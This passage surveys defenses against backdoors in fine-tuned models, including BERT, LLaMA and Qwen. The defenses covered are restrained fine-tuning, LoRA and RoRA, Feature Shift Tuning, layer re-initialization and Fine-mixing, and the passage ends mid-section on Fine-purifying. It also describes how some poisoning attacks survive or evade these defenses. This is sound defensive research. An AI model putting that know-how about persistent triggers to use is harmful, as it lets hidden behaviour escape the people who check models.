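They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on poisoned film reviews and tested it repeatedly during training. Clean accuracy rose first, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose only later. In the early period, which they call the moderate-fitting stage, the model learns what most of the examples have in common. In the overfitting stage that follows, it also learns the rarer connection between the trigger and the label. Stopping training between the two stages gives a model that has learned the task but not the backdoor.

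Even without an attack, a model learns the majority task before the minority task. Zhu, Qin and colleagues trained a model to classify a mix of 6,920 film reviews and 464 news articles. When they cut training from ten epochs to one, accuracy fell from 94.95% to 93.68% on the reviews and from 92.79% to 83.92% on the news articles.

They tried three ways of keeping a model in the early stage: training for one or two epochs instead of ten, lowering the learning rate (from 0.00002 to 0.0000005), and reducing the model's capacity to change through parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the pretrained weights and train a few added or selected ones. An adapter, for example, is a small trainable module inserted into each layer.

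Ordinary adapters turned out to learn the backdoor anyway. Zhu, Qin and colleagues therefore generated all the adapter weights together from a short list of numbers:

adapter weights = P₂(σ(P₁(e)))

Here, e is a trainable vector, P₁ compresses it to k numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and P₂ expands the k numbers into every weight of every adapter. The number k is the bottleneck. On film reviews with meaningless words as triggers, reducing k from 32 to 4 lowered the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11% and clean accuracy from 94.51% to 93.68%.

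Capacity may not be the reason. P₂ has at least one trainable parameter for each adapter weight, so even with k = 1, training could in principle reach any setting of the adapters, including one with a backdoor. The bottleneck probably changes the path that training takes, much as a lower learning rate does. If so, it only delays the backdoor, and a user who trains for long enough may still end up with one.

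Restraint works only if the trigger is harder to learn than the task. One attack rewrites sentences to follow an unusual grammatical pattern. On AG News, a set of short news articles, its attack success rate (ASR) hardly declined when Zhu, Qin and colleagues cut the epochs or the learning rate. They suggest that the rewriting changes the articles so much that the model learns the pattern early. Cutting capacity was somewhat more effective here. Restraint also struggled against other triggers that affect the whole input. With the tightest bottleneck, the ASR on film reviews was still 42% for an inserted sentence and 61% for text rewritten in a biblical style. For an image classifier, fewer epochs and a lower learning rate gave some protection against a patch but none against a blended pattern.

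The attacker can also make the trigger less rare by poisoning more examples. With the tightest bottleneck and the grammatical trigger, the ASR on film reviews rose from 42% when 10% of the examples were poisoned to 66% when 20% were. With meaningless words as the trigger, it stayed below 15% at every poisoning rate up to 12.5%.

### A backdoor in the data and a backdoor in the weights

The two recommendations address backdoors in different places. Moderate-fitting keeps a clean model from learning a backdoor from the fine-tuning data, so smaller changes to the model are better. A backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint is already in the weights. Small changes leave it there, so the user has to make large ones, using data that won't reintroduce it.

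Parameter-efficient fine-tuning shows both effects. Its most popular form is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s·BA

For a layer with 1,024 inputs and outputs, W has over a million entries. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so LoRA trains about 16,000 numbers. The constant s scales the product BA.

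Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, trained clean BERT models on poisoned data. LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most of their six tasks, by up to 30% on some, even though its learning rate was ten times as high. They attribute this to the low-rank update, which can move the weights in fewer directions and so leaves less room for a trigger. They recommend the lowest rank that still performs the task well. However, LoRA was less robust than full fine-tuning when an attacker gave random examples the wrong labels.

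The result is reversed for inherited backdoors. Zhao, Gan and colleagues trained backdoored language models on clean film reviews in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024). The attacker had planted the backdoor using other reviews, except in the last row of the table, where the attacker had the user's own data. Prompt-tuning trains only a few artificial word vectors placed before the text.

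| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, inserted sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, grammatical pattern | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA, inserted sentence, same data | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

LoRA and prompt-tuning left most of these backdoors almost untouched. A user who follows the moderate-fitting advice with a backdoored checkpoint will therefore probably keep the backdoor, and clean accuracy won't reveal it. With LLaMA and the inserted sentence, LoRA reached 96.1% accuracy, two points higher than full fine-tuning.

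Full fine-tuning did better in every row, but it was only sometimes good enough. When the attacker had the user's data, full fine-tuning failed completely against the inserted sentence. Zhao, Gan and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives more easily when the user's data resemble the attacker's. That agrees with the standalone results for images, where the model already fits the clean data, so fine-tuning changes it little.

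### How large an update has to be

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) argues that LoRA fails mainly because of the size and direction of its updates. The common explanation is that its low rank limits what it can overwrite. The paper analyzes a single linear layer. For an input with a trigger, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label, and the backdoor works while the margin is negative.

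Let σ(W) be the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch an input. Up to a common constant, the frozen weights contribute −b·σ(W) to the margin, where b measures the strength of the backdoor. The LoRA update contributes at least s·a·σ(BA). The number a measures how strongly the update supports the correct label on clean inputs, minus how much the trigger can disturb it. If a is positive, the correct label is sure to win when

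s > (b / a) × σ(W) / σ(BA)

Suppose b is 0.5, a is 0.25 and the pretrained matrix stretches inputs 20 times as much as the update does. Then s has to exceed 40. Liang and colleagues used typical LoRA settings, which give s = 2.

Luong and Chen confirmed the pattern on LLaMA by increasing s after training. The ASR stayed near its maximum for small and moderate values and then dropped sharply, but at s = 128 clean accuracy fell too. Sha and colleagues found the same trade-off with the learning rate, although increasing s enlarges the whole update after training rather than each step during it.

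RoRA tries to improve the direction of the update so that it needs less scaling up. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the pretrained contribution, which forces the update to learn the task. It also penalizes updates that point in the same directions as the pretrained weights. After training, it scales each layer's update until σ(s·BA) equals σ(W). On film reviews with a rare-word trigger, BERT's ASR was 7.5% with RoRA, 99.7% with LoRA and 77.6% with full fine-tuning. RoRA's accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above LoRA's, and training took only a little longer.

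RoRA is promising for users who can't train a whole model, but it can fail without warning. On LLaMA, switching off 10% of the pretrained contribution left an ASR of 2%, but switching off only 5% left it at 54%. Luong and Chen leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

Their experiments add to the doubts about full fine-tuning. On customer reviews, it left LLaMA with ASRs of 99.6% for a rare word and 90.2% for an inserted sentence. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, it left ASRs of at least 98% for every model and trigger. The grammar result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker's target label was "ungrammatical", which a clean model might well give to a sentence with a stray "mn" in it.

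### Backdoors that withstand fine-tuning

Recent attacks give more reason for caution about learning rates that once seemed adequate. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) plants a backdoor in the final layers of image classifiers and then fine-tunes those layers at a rate of 0.01, with about 500 clean images in the case of CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs, the ASR depended heavily on the type of network:

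| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Above 99% | 93.5% to 40.3% | Above 99% |
| House numbers | 75.5% to 71.1% | Down to 3.1% | 95.5% to 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | 75.0% to 4.9% | 60.8% to 21.9% | 70.8% to 56.2% |

Sha and colleagues and Zhu, Wei and colleagues used ResNet-18, with minor variations, for the main results above. In this test, ResNet-18 lost its backdoor more readily than the vision transformer on all three datasets, so those results may be too optimistic about other networks. On CIFAR-10, the small network's clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% in the first epoch, nearly matching a clean network's 80.2%, while its backdoor kept working. A defender could easily mistake this recovery for proof that fine-tuning had repaired the model. However, the fine-tuning was milder than super-fine-tuning, with a tenth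 of the peak rate and most of the network frozen, so whether the backdoor would survive super-fine-tuning is an open question.

Some attackers prepare for fine-tuning, as Kurita and colleagues did with their penalty. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the P-Trojan attack does so with trigger words chosen to make the gradients for the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with a backdoor in film-review classification, by training it further on mathematics and programming problems. Updating all the weights lowered the ASR to 67% and accuracy on film reviews to 81%. Mixing clean film reviews back into the training data raised accuracy to 87.8% and the ASR to 100%. Freezing some of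 the parameters also preserved both accuracy and the backdoor.

Super-fine-tuning alternates between forgetting and repair, and relies on small steps on clean data to restore accuracy without restoring the backdoor. With P-Trojan, however, the clean examples that restored accuracy also restored the backdoor. This casts doubt on any schedule that alternates in this way.

A higher learning rate still seems to help in larger language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted several backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and trained the model to ignore one of them. The others weakened too, especially at higher learning rates. The defender has to know one trigger, so the test isn't directly comparable with clean fine-tuning, but it suggests that larger updates can weaken backdoors the defender hasn't identified.

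### When neither the checkpoint nor the data is trustworthy

Many users have reason to distrust both the pretrained model and the labeled dataset, because they download both from strangers. Neither a high learning rate nor restraint is enough for them. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate on the suspect dataset may remove the old backdoor but teach the model a new one, while restrained fine-tuning may avoid the new backdoor but keep the old one.

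The evidence favors separating the two jobs and doing them in this order:

1. Collect a small set of examples that the user has labeled or checked herself, and fine-tune the whole model hard on it. For images, FT-SAM has the best results with so little data, since 500 pictures were enough on CIFAR-10.
2. Freeze the cleaned weights and train on the suspect dataset with restraint, using a low-rank method, few epochs and a low learning rate. Stop when accuracy on the trusted examples levels off.

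Freezing the weights preserves whatever is already there, which helps in the second step but hurts in the first. None of the papers discussed here tested the whole sequence, so its success is inferred from separate experiments. The most worrying case is a single attacker who supplied both downloads and used the same trigger in each. The second step would then reteach the model the backdoor that the first step had just removed, and models tend to relearn removed backdoors faster than they learn new ones. The model could also learn a whole-sentence trigger from the dataset despite the restraint, as happened with the grammatical pattern on AG News.

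A user who can't train the whole model could use RoRA for the first step, or leave the backdoor in place and try to block the inputs that activate it. Zhao, Gan and colleagues propose such a filter. They train a second copy of the backdoored model, using a parameter-efficient method, on clean texts with random labels. The copy's confidence drops on ordinary texts but stays high on texts with the trigger, because the training barely affects the backdoor. The user then rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold such as 70%.

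With LLaMA, LoRA and the inserted-sentence trigger, the filter reduced the ASR from 100% to zero and accuracy from 96.1% to 94.5%. It was much weaker against the grammatical trigger when the attacker had the user's data, leaving an ASR of 55%. The filter also needs clean training texts, so a user whose only data come from the suspect dataset can't rely on it either. A few hundred hand-checked examples would probably help that user more than any choice of learning rate.

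## Re-initializing part of the network: Feature Shift Tuning

Most image results that favor fine-tuning come from tests in which the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, but an attacker who can slip only a few examples into a dataset would poison far less. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) varied the poisoning rate from 20% down to 0.5% and found that backdoors planted with fewer examples were harder to remove. The paper's method replaces the classifier head's weights with random ones and keeps the new weights from returning to the original ones.

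### Why rare poisoning is harder to remove

Min and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 in four ways: with a patch, a blended pattern, a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and a clean-label attack. The defender had 2% of the training data, all clean, and tried two ordinary methods. Fine-tuning updates every weight. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only the head, which gives each class c the score

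score(c) = w_c · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the encoder's vector for image x and w_c is the head's list of weights for that class.

Both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above, where linear probing lowered the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% for every attack and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Both failed against the patch and the two patterns at rates of 5% and below. They still removed the clean-label backdoor at 5%, but not at lower rates. Their one apparent success against the image-specific pattern, at 0.5%, is weak evidence because that backdoor worked only half the time to begin with.

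To find out why, Min and colleagues plotted the encoder's vectors for the blended attack in two dimensions. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together. Training the head can't help in the mixed case, because any weights that label the clean target images correctly will give the triggered ones the same label.

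The number of poisoned images may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 has only 500 of them at a 1% poisoning rate, but about 5,000 at 10%. That is as many as in a whole class, and the network may learn them almost as a separate class.

The 10% threshold doesn't always hold, since blended patterns survived ordinary fine-tuning at that poisoning rate in tests by Zhu, Wei and colleagues and by Sha and colleagues. The learning rate probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Defenders don't know the poisoning rate, so they need a method that also works when it is low.

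### Two ways to use a new head

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes the starting weights of ordinary fine-tuning as trapped in a "backdoor region", which training on clean error alone struggles to leave. A random head makes that error large at once. Min and colleagues tried two versions:

- FT-init gives the model a random head and trains the whole network.
- FE-tuning gives it a random head, freezes that head and trains only the encoder.

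The table shows averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| FT-init (new head, trained) | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| FE-tuning (new head, frozen) | 15.1% | 91.8% |

These results support the explanation better than the plots do, since a two-dimensional plot can distort distances. With a frozen random head, the encoder has to change its vectors to fit weights unrelated to the old ones. In the plots, this separated the triggered images from the target class. When the head also trains, as in FT-init, it can adapt to the old vectors, so the encoder needs to change less. The plots showed the two groups still mixed after FT-init.

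Freezing the head lowers accuracy because the encoder must adapt to the head's random weights. FE-tuning is also less reliable than its average suggests, leaving an ASR of 65% against the clean-label attack at 1% poisoning. FT-init was erratic even against the simple patch, with an ASR of 17% at 1% poisoning and 79% at 0.5%.

### The Feature Shift Tuning objective

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) also starts with a random head and trains the whole network, but it penalizes the new head for resembling the old one. Write θ for the encoder's weights, w for all the new head's weights in one long list, and w₀ for the old head's weights in the same order. FST looks for the θ and w that minimize

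L(θ, w) + α (w · w₀), subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

The first term, L, is the classification error on the defender's clean images. Minimizing it keeps the model accurate on its task and lets the head adjust to the encoder, which FE-tuning does not. With L alone, the method would be FT-init.

The second term is the inner product of the two heads, which is the sum of each new weight times its old counterpart. The defender wants to push the triggered images' vectors away from those of the target class, but she has no triggered images. She uses the old head as a substitute because its weights for the target class point toward the region where the two groups are mixed. The gradient of this term with respect to w is αw₀, so each training step subtracts a small multiple of the old head from the new one, even when the error on clean images is almost zero. This keeps the new head from returning to the old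 weights, so the encoder has to move its vectors to restore accuracy.

The constraint on length keeps the second term under control. Suppose the old head had just two weights, (3, 4), which gives it a length of 5. A new head of (4, −3) has an inner product of 0 with it, and (−3, −4) has −25. But (−30, −40) has −250, so training could lower the total without limit by making the weights larger, and the classification error would soon hardly count. When both heads have the same length, the inner product is

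w · w₀ = ‖w₀‖² × cos(angle between the heads)

With the length of w fixed, only its direction matters, and the second term can't fall below −α‖w₀‖². FST takes an ordinary training step and then rescales w to its original length. The rescaling stabilized training, and FST needed 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for the other fine-tuning methods in the same tests.

### Results on finished classifiers

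The next table gives average ASRs at low poisoning rates, mostly 5%, 1% and 0.5%, with clean accuracy in brackets. The experiments on the first two datasets use ResNet-18 and 2% of the training data for purification. The others use Swin, an image transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset, and 5% of the training data.

| Dataset | No defense | FE-tuning | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
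| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% (94.1%) | 11.8% (91.5%) | 43.9% (93.4%) | 0.5% (93.1%) |
| Traffic signs | 82.1% (97.4%) | 43.9% (95.2%) | 67.0% (97.3%) | 0.4% (96.2%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% (85.4%) | 0.3% (72.3%) | 0.4% (80.3%) | 0.3% (80.0%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.4% (85.2%) | 0.0% (71.5%) | 1.9% (80.4%) | 0.2% (79.7%) |

FST did well on average and was also consistent. Its worst result in 19 tests on CIFAR-10 was 3.1%. It kept the overall ASR on CIFAR-10 below 2% with only 50 clean images (five per class), which a user could label by hand in a few minutes.

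FT-SAM, which had the best results with 500 images at a 10% poisoning rate, did much worse here, with an average ASR of 22.1% on CIFAR-10. The comparison may be unfair, because Min and colleagues wrote their own simplified version of FT-SAM before the original code was public. Still, FST looks like the better first choice for a finished classifier when the poisoning rate is unknown.

The penalty seems to matter less for Swin. FT-init did almost as well as FST on it, and Min and colleagues set α to only 0.001, compared with 0.2 on CIFAR-10. They planted the Swin backdoors by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model for ten epochs, so the backdoors may have depended heavily on the head. All three methods also lowered Swin's accuracy by roughly five points or more, a large loss if the model had no backdoor.

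How well FST works depends on which layers it treats as the head. VGG19-BN, an older convolutional network, ends in several linear layers, and penalizing only the last one failed to remove the backdoors. When Min and colleagues penalized the inner products for all of the final linear layers, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 6.2%, though results varied widely between attacks.

### Attackers who control where triggered images fall

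Some attacks mix triggered and clean images in feature space. The Adaptive-Blend attack, for example, poisons only 0.3% of the images and adds the trigger to some others without changing their labels. FST reduced its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 83.0% to 1.4%. FST also reduced the ASR to below 1% for an attack in which the attacker controlled the training and penalized differences between clean and triggered vectors. These attacks are hard tests of Min and colleagues' explanation, but their designers wanted to evade defenses that look for separate clusters, not to evade FST.

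Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, take the opposite approach. Their attack gives each image its own faint trigger, changing no pixel by more than 4 parts in 255, and aims to place the triggered images where clean images are rare. Clean examples then say little about how the model should treat that region, so fine-tuning has little reason to change it. With a clean set of 2%, FST left the following ASRs:

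| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| 1% | 79.4% | 40.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.5% | 60.2% | 71.3% | 31.5% |

It left at most 13.8% for six older attacks on the same datasets.

The DSA results show a gap in the separation argument. If triggered images lie apart from clean ones, a head can in principle give them different labels, but nothing in the clean data requires it to, so separation alone does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed.

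However, the size of these numbers is uncertain for two reasons. First, Wang, Li and Wong may have tested a different method, because they describe FST once as using sharpness-aware training and once as updating selected weights, and neither description matches Min and colleagues' objective. Second, the attack also optimizes its triggers, with a small weight, to make a clean classifier choose the target class. Some triggered images might therefore fool a model that has no backdoor, in which case even perfect purification would leave an ASR above zero.

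An attacker who supplies the whole checkpoint also supplies the old head. They could perhaps attack FST more directly by choosing that head's weights so that moving away from them does little to weaken the backdoor.

### Encoders that arrive without a head

A user who downloads a bare encoder adds a random head anyway, so she is already doing FT-init if she then trains the whole model. That was enough against BadEncoder in Sha and colleagues' test, but it doesn't stop NeuBA, which ties each trigger to a fixed vector. Zhang and colleagues tried several random heads, and in most cases a trigger still forced one label nearly 100% of the time.

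FST can't run directly on a bare encoder because the encoder has no original head weights, w₀, to move away from. The user could first train a head on the frozen encoder and use its weights as w₀. This might work against BadEncoder, which places triggered images near a real class, so the trained head would point toward them. It is less likely to work against NeuBA, whose vectors are arbitrary and needn't lie near any class in the clean data. FE-tuning is easier to apply to a bare encoder because it needs no original head, but Min and colleagues tested both methods only on finished classifiers.

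The other option is to reset the encoder's upper layers. Zhang and colleagues tried this on BERT, resetting its last main layer, the small "pooler" layer that follows it, or both. Resetting only the pooler worked best. The table shows the ASR for each label the attacker might target.

| Task | Forced label | No defense | Pooler reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Negative | 100% | 58.0% |
| Film reviews | Positive | 93.0% | 7.2% |
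| Toxicity | Toxic | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Toxicity | Not toxic | 99.9% | 26.6% |
| Spam | Spam | 92.5% | 1.9% |
| Spam | Not spam | 99.2% | 26.7% |

Performance on clean text hardly changed. However, the user doesn't know which label the attacker wants, so the protection is only as good as the worse row for each task. For example, an attacker could still get most harmless comments labeled toxic, or many positive reviews labeled negative.

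On the image network VGGNet, resetting the last layer left attack success rates at 97.8% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting more layers reduced accuracy too much for the method to be useful. They conclude that the backdoor is stored mainly in the top layers in BERT but not in VGGNet.

There is a simple reason why resetting the top can fail. Let h(x) be the output of the layers that the user keeps, and g the layers above them, including the head. If the kept layers already turn every triggered input into roughly the same vector v, then

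g(h(triggered x)) ≈ g(v)

for any reasonably smooth g, whether old, random or retrained. All triggered inputs still get the same answer. Resetting g may change which label that is, but only changing h can make the model respond to the rest of the input again.

Later tests are less encouraging than the BERT results. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared re-initialization with their own defense on nine language tasks. Re-initialization lowered NeuBA's average ASR on BERT from 45% to 35%, compared with 11% for clean BERT. Against two versions of POR, a related attack that also ties triggers to preset vectors, the average fell from 90% to 86% and from 91% to 81%. Re-initialization left clean accuracy about the same but was mostly ineffective against the attacks.

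Resetting more layers can eventually remove the backdoor. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called TransTroj. It first optimizes a trigger until even a clean encoder gives triggered images vectors similar to the target class's, then trains the encoder to make them more similar. In a test on ResNet-18, the defender had to reset the last four convolutional layers to remove the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell from 88.33% to 79.49%.

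### Resetting weights throughout the network

A defender can also spread the resetting over many layers instead of discarding the top ones. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) copies the suspect classifier and replaces a fraction of the weights in each layer of the copy with random values. The fraction varies by layer because backdoor neurons sit at different depths in different networks. The method then trains the copy to match the original's outputs on clean images. Those images contain no trigger, so the copy isn't trained directly on the backdoor behavior. They also need no labels, which helps users who can collect clean data but can't label much of it.

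*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) resets only the neurons it identifies as related to the backdoor. During retraining, a penalty keeps those neurons' weights away from their old values, much as FST does for the head. Resetting only these neurons preserves more of the network, but any backdoor neuron the method misses keeps its old weights.

Random changes to the weights are not enough if fine-tuning can undo them. Liu and colleagues suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, and *PBP* (2024) does this for malware classifiers. It reports that models often converge back to the backdoored function, even when the fine-tuning data are clean. *PBP* therefore also uses a mask to suppress the neurons most closely associated with the backdoor.

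## Pulling weights back toward a trusted copy: Fine-mixing

Re-initialization erases whatever a weight held, useful or not. A defender who has a trusted copy of the same model can use that copy's weights instead. Such copies are often available for language models. For example, a user may want a film-review classifier that a stranger fine-tuned from Google's BERT and uploaded. She doesn't trust the stranger's weights, but she can still download the original BERT, which she does trust.

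### A penalty on distance from the trusted weights

The simplest way to use the trusted copy is to add a term to the training objective. Write w for the model's weights, w₀ for the trusted ones and L for the error on clean data. The defender starts from the suspect weights and minimizes

L(w) + (α/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

where ‖w − w₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed this penalty to help image classifiers keep what they had learned in pretraining. (Ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero instead, and needs no reference.) A new classifier head has no counterpart in w₀, so they pull its weights toward zero.

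In their method, w₀ is the checkpoint the user downloaded. If that checkpoint has a backdoor, the penalty helps preserve it. A defender therefore has to set w₀ to a trusted copy.

The strength α trades the task against the pull. Suppose one weight contributes an error of (c/2)(w − a)², where a is the value that suits the clean data best and c measures how much the clean data depend on that weight. The total is smallest at

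w = (c·a + α·w₀) / (c + α)

With c = 1, a = 0.8 and w₀ = 0.2, the resulting weight is about 0.75 when α is 0.1, 0.5 when α is 1, and 0.25 when α is 10. A weak penalty leaves the weight near its best value for the task, while a strong one discards most of what was learned from the task.

If c is zero, the result is w₀ for any positive α. This case matters most for backdoors, because ordinary fine-tuning gives no gradient to weights that are inactive on clean data. The penalty does, but it can move them slowly. Each step closes a fraction ηα of the remaining gap to w₀, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand steps close 63% of the gap when α is 1 and 10% when α is 0.1.

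The suspect weights don't appear in this objective and serve only as the starting point for training. The starting point doesn't affect the final result in the one-weight example, but in a real network it influences which of many good solutions training reaches. Still, a long run with a strong penalty may keep little of what the stranger's training added. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine did not test the penalty against backdoors.

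### Mixing two sets of weights

Fine-mixing keeps part of the suspect model explicitly. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, choose at random which weights to take from each model, then fine-tune the mixture on a few clean examples. The mixing step is

mixed = m × suspect + (1 − m) × trusted

where the mask m holds a 0 or a 1 for every weight. A 1 keeps the suspect model's weight, and a 0 takes the trusted model's. Here is an invented example with four weights:

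| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Suspect model | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed model | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The mixture keeps 50% of the suspect model's weights. The paper calls this share the reserve ratio, but one passage uses the term for the share taken from the trusted model. Keeping more of the suspect model generally raises both clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR).

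If the third weight carries the backdoor, this mask happens to remove it. The squared distance from the trusted model falls from 0.67 to 0.02, whereas a mask that kept only the third weight would leave 0.64. Which weights the mask keeps matters much less to the distance in a network with millions of weights, where keeping a random 20% leaves about 20% of the squared distance. Mixing damages both the backdoor and the task, and fine-tuning on clean examples then repairs only the task. In one test on film reviews, mixing alone disabled the backdoor when the mixture kept about 30% of the suspect weights, but accuracy dropped sharply without fine-tuning.

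The defender can't measure the ASR, so she uses accuracy to choose the share of weights to keep, much as in fine-pruning. She tries keeping 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, fine-tunes each mixture, and stops at the first one whose accuracy passes a threshold.

### Resetting the trigger word

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every word in its vocabulary. Some attacks plant the backdoor mainly in the embedding of a rare trigger word. Clean fine-tuning barely changes that embedding, and random mixing also leaves part of the backdoor in place.

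Zhang, Lyu and colleagues handle embeddings separately, in a step called embedding purification. For every word, they measure how far its embedding has moved from the trusted one, and compute

score = length of the change / log(max(f, 20))

where f is how often the word occurs in a large sample of normal text. Training updates a word's embedding when the word appears, and the paper argues, by analogy with a random walk, that the total movement should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances. A trigger appears far more often in the poisoned data than in normal text, so it moves too far for its frequency. The floor of 20 keeps very rare words from getting high scores just because the denominator is tiny.

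In one backdoored film-review model, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1. The defender doesn't know what score separates triggers from ordinary words, so she resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their trusted embeddings. She keeps the suspect model's other embeddings and applies random mixing only to the rest of the network. Resetting 100 words worked about as well, but resetting more than 1,000 could slightly reduce accuracy.

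This step helped most against an attack that changes only the trigger's embedding. Adding it to Fine-mixing lowered the ASR from 44.6% to 14.3%.

### Results with 64 clean examples

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested the full method on BERT with SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They gave the defender 64 clean examples and set the accuracy threshold at 89%. These are averages over seven attacks that use a rare word or an inserted sentence as the trigger:

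| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model, no defense | 91.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 91.4% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.1% | 100% |
| Fine-mixing | 89.5% | 16.6% |
| Clean BERT tuned on the same 64 examples | 76.1% | – |

A model with 89.5% accuracy misclassifies about one sentence in ten anyway, so ordinary mistakes probably account for much of the remaining 16.6%. The method also lowered the ASR from 97.5% to 22.1% when the trigger was a grammatical pattern.

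However, the defender in these tests relied on more than 64 examples. The researchers chose the share of weights to keep by measuring accuracy on the full validation set, which they also used to report the results. A user with only 64 labeled sentences would need them for both training and choosing the share. She could easily choose the wrong one, because each sentence changes the measured accuracy by 1.6 points.

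A case from IMDB (longer film reviews) suggests that the share of suspect weights kept in the mixture matters. The average ASR on IMDB was 17.9%, but one backdoor with a rare-word trigger still worked 66.2% of the time after Fine-mixing. In that case, the mixture had kept half of the suspect weights outside the embeddings to reach the 91% accuracy threshold, compared with 10% to 30% on SST-2. Clean accuracy was 91.9%, so the user could not have detected the remaining backdoor from anything she could measure.

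Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the defense and penalizes changes to the trigger word's embedding so that it doesn't stand out. With slightly higher accuracy thresholds, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 21.9% on SST-2 and 32.5% on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. A variant that kept the most-changed suspect weights did much worse, at 59.5% and 60.2%. Fine-mixing's random mask is harder to plan for because the attacker can't know which weights will survive.

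But this attacker prepares only for the embedding step. Anyone can download the same public BERT, so an attacker could simulate the whole defense, mixing and fine-tuning repeatedly during training until the backdoor survives most masks. The paper doesn't include a test of this stronger attack.

### Why use the suspect model at all?

On SST-2, discarding the suspect model and fine-tuning the trusted copy instead would lower accuracy by 13 points, because 64 examples are too few to teach BERT the task. The suspect model has already learned it from thousands of examples.

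The argument weakens as she collects more data. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues repeated a difficult QNLI test, with a sentence as the trigger, using larger clean sets:

| Clean examples | Clean BERT, accuracy | Fine-mixing, accuracy | Fine-mixing, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| 128 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 77.2% |
| 256 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 60.7% |
| 512 | 75.2% | 80.3% | 21.9% |

With 64 examples, using the suspect model adds 34 points of accuracy, but the backdoor remains. With 512, the backdoor is mostly gone and the gain shrinks to five points, partly because the mixture keeps only a tenth of the suspect weights. For a small classifier like this one, a user who can label 512 examples can probably label a few thousand, and fine-tuning the trusted copy on those is safer than any purification method.

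Fine-mixing makes more sense when the extra training is expensive to repeat, as with a large language model that has been trained to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, a model about sixty times the size of BERT, and every mixing ratio they tried removed the backdoor. The performance loss, which they measured on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, depended mostly on which clean examples the defender drew. A twin model that had never contained a backdoor showed the same instability. One run is therefore not enough to estimate the loss, and it is better to repeat Fine-mixing with several samples of clean data.

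The ratio is also easy to set carelessly. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses Fine-mixing as a baseline for instruction-tuned models and keeps half of the suspect weights, the same share at which the IMDB backdoor still worked.

### Fine-purifying: resetting the weights that drifted abnormally

A random mask discards useful weights along with harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, try to tell them apart. Their method, Fine-purifying, compares how far each weight has drifted from its trusted value with how much the clean data depend on it:

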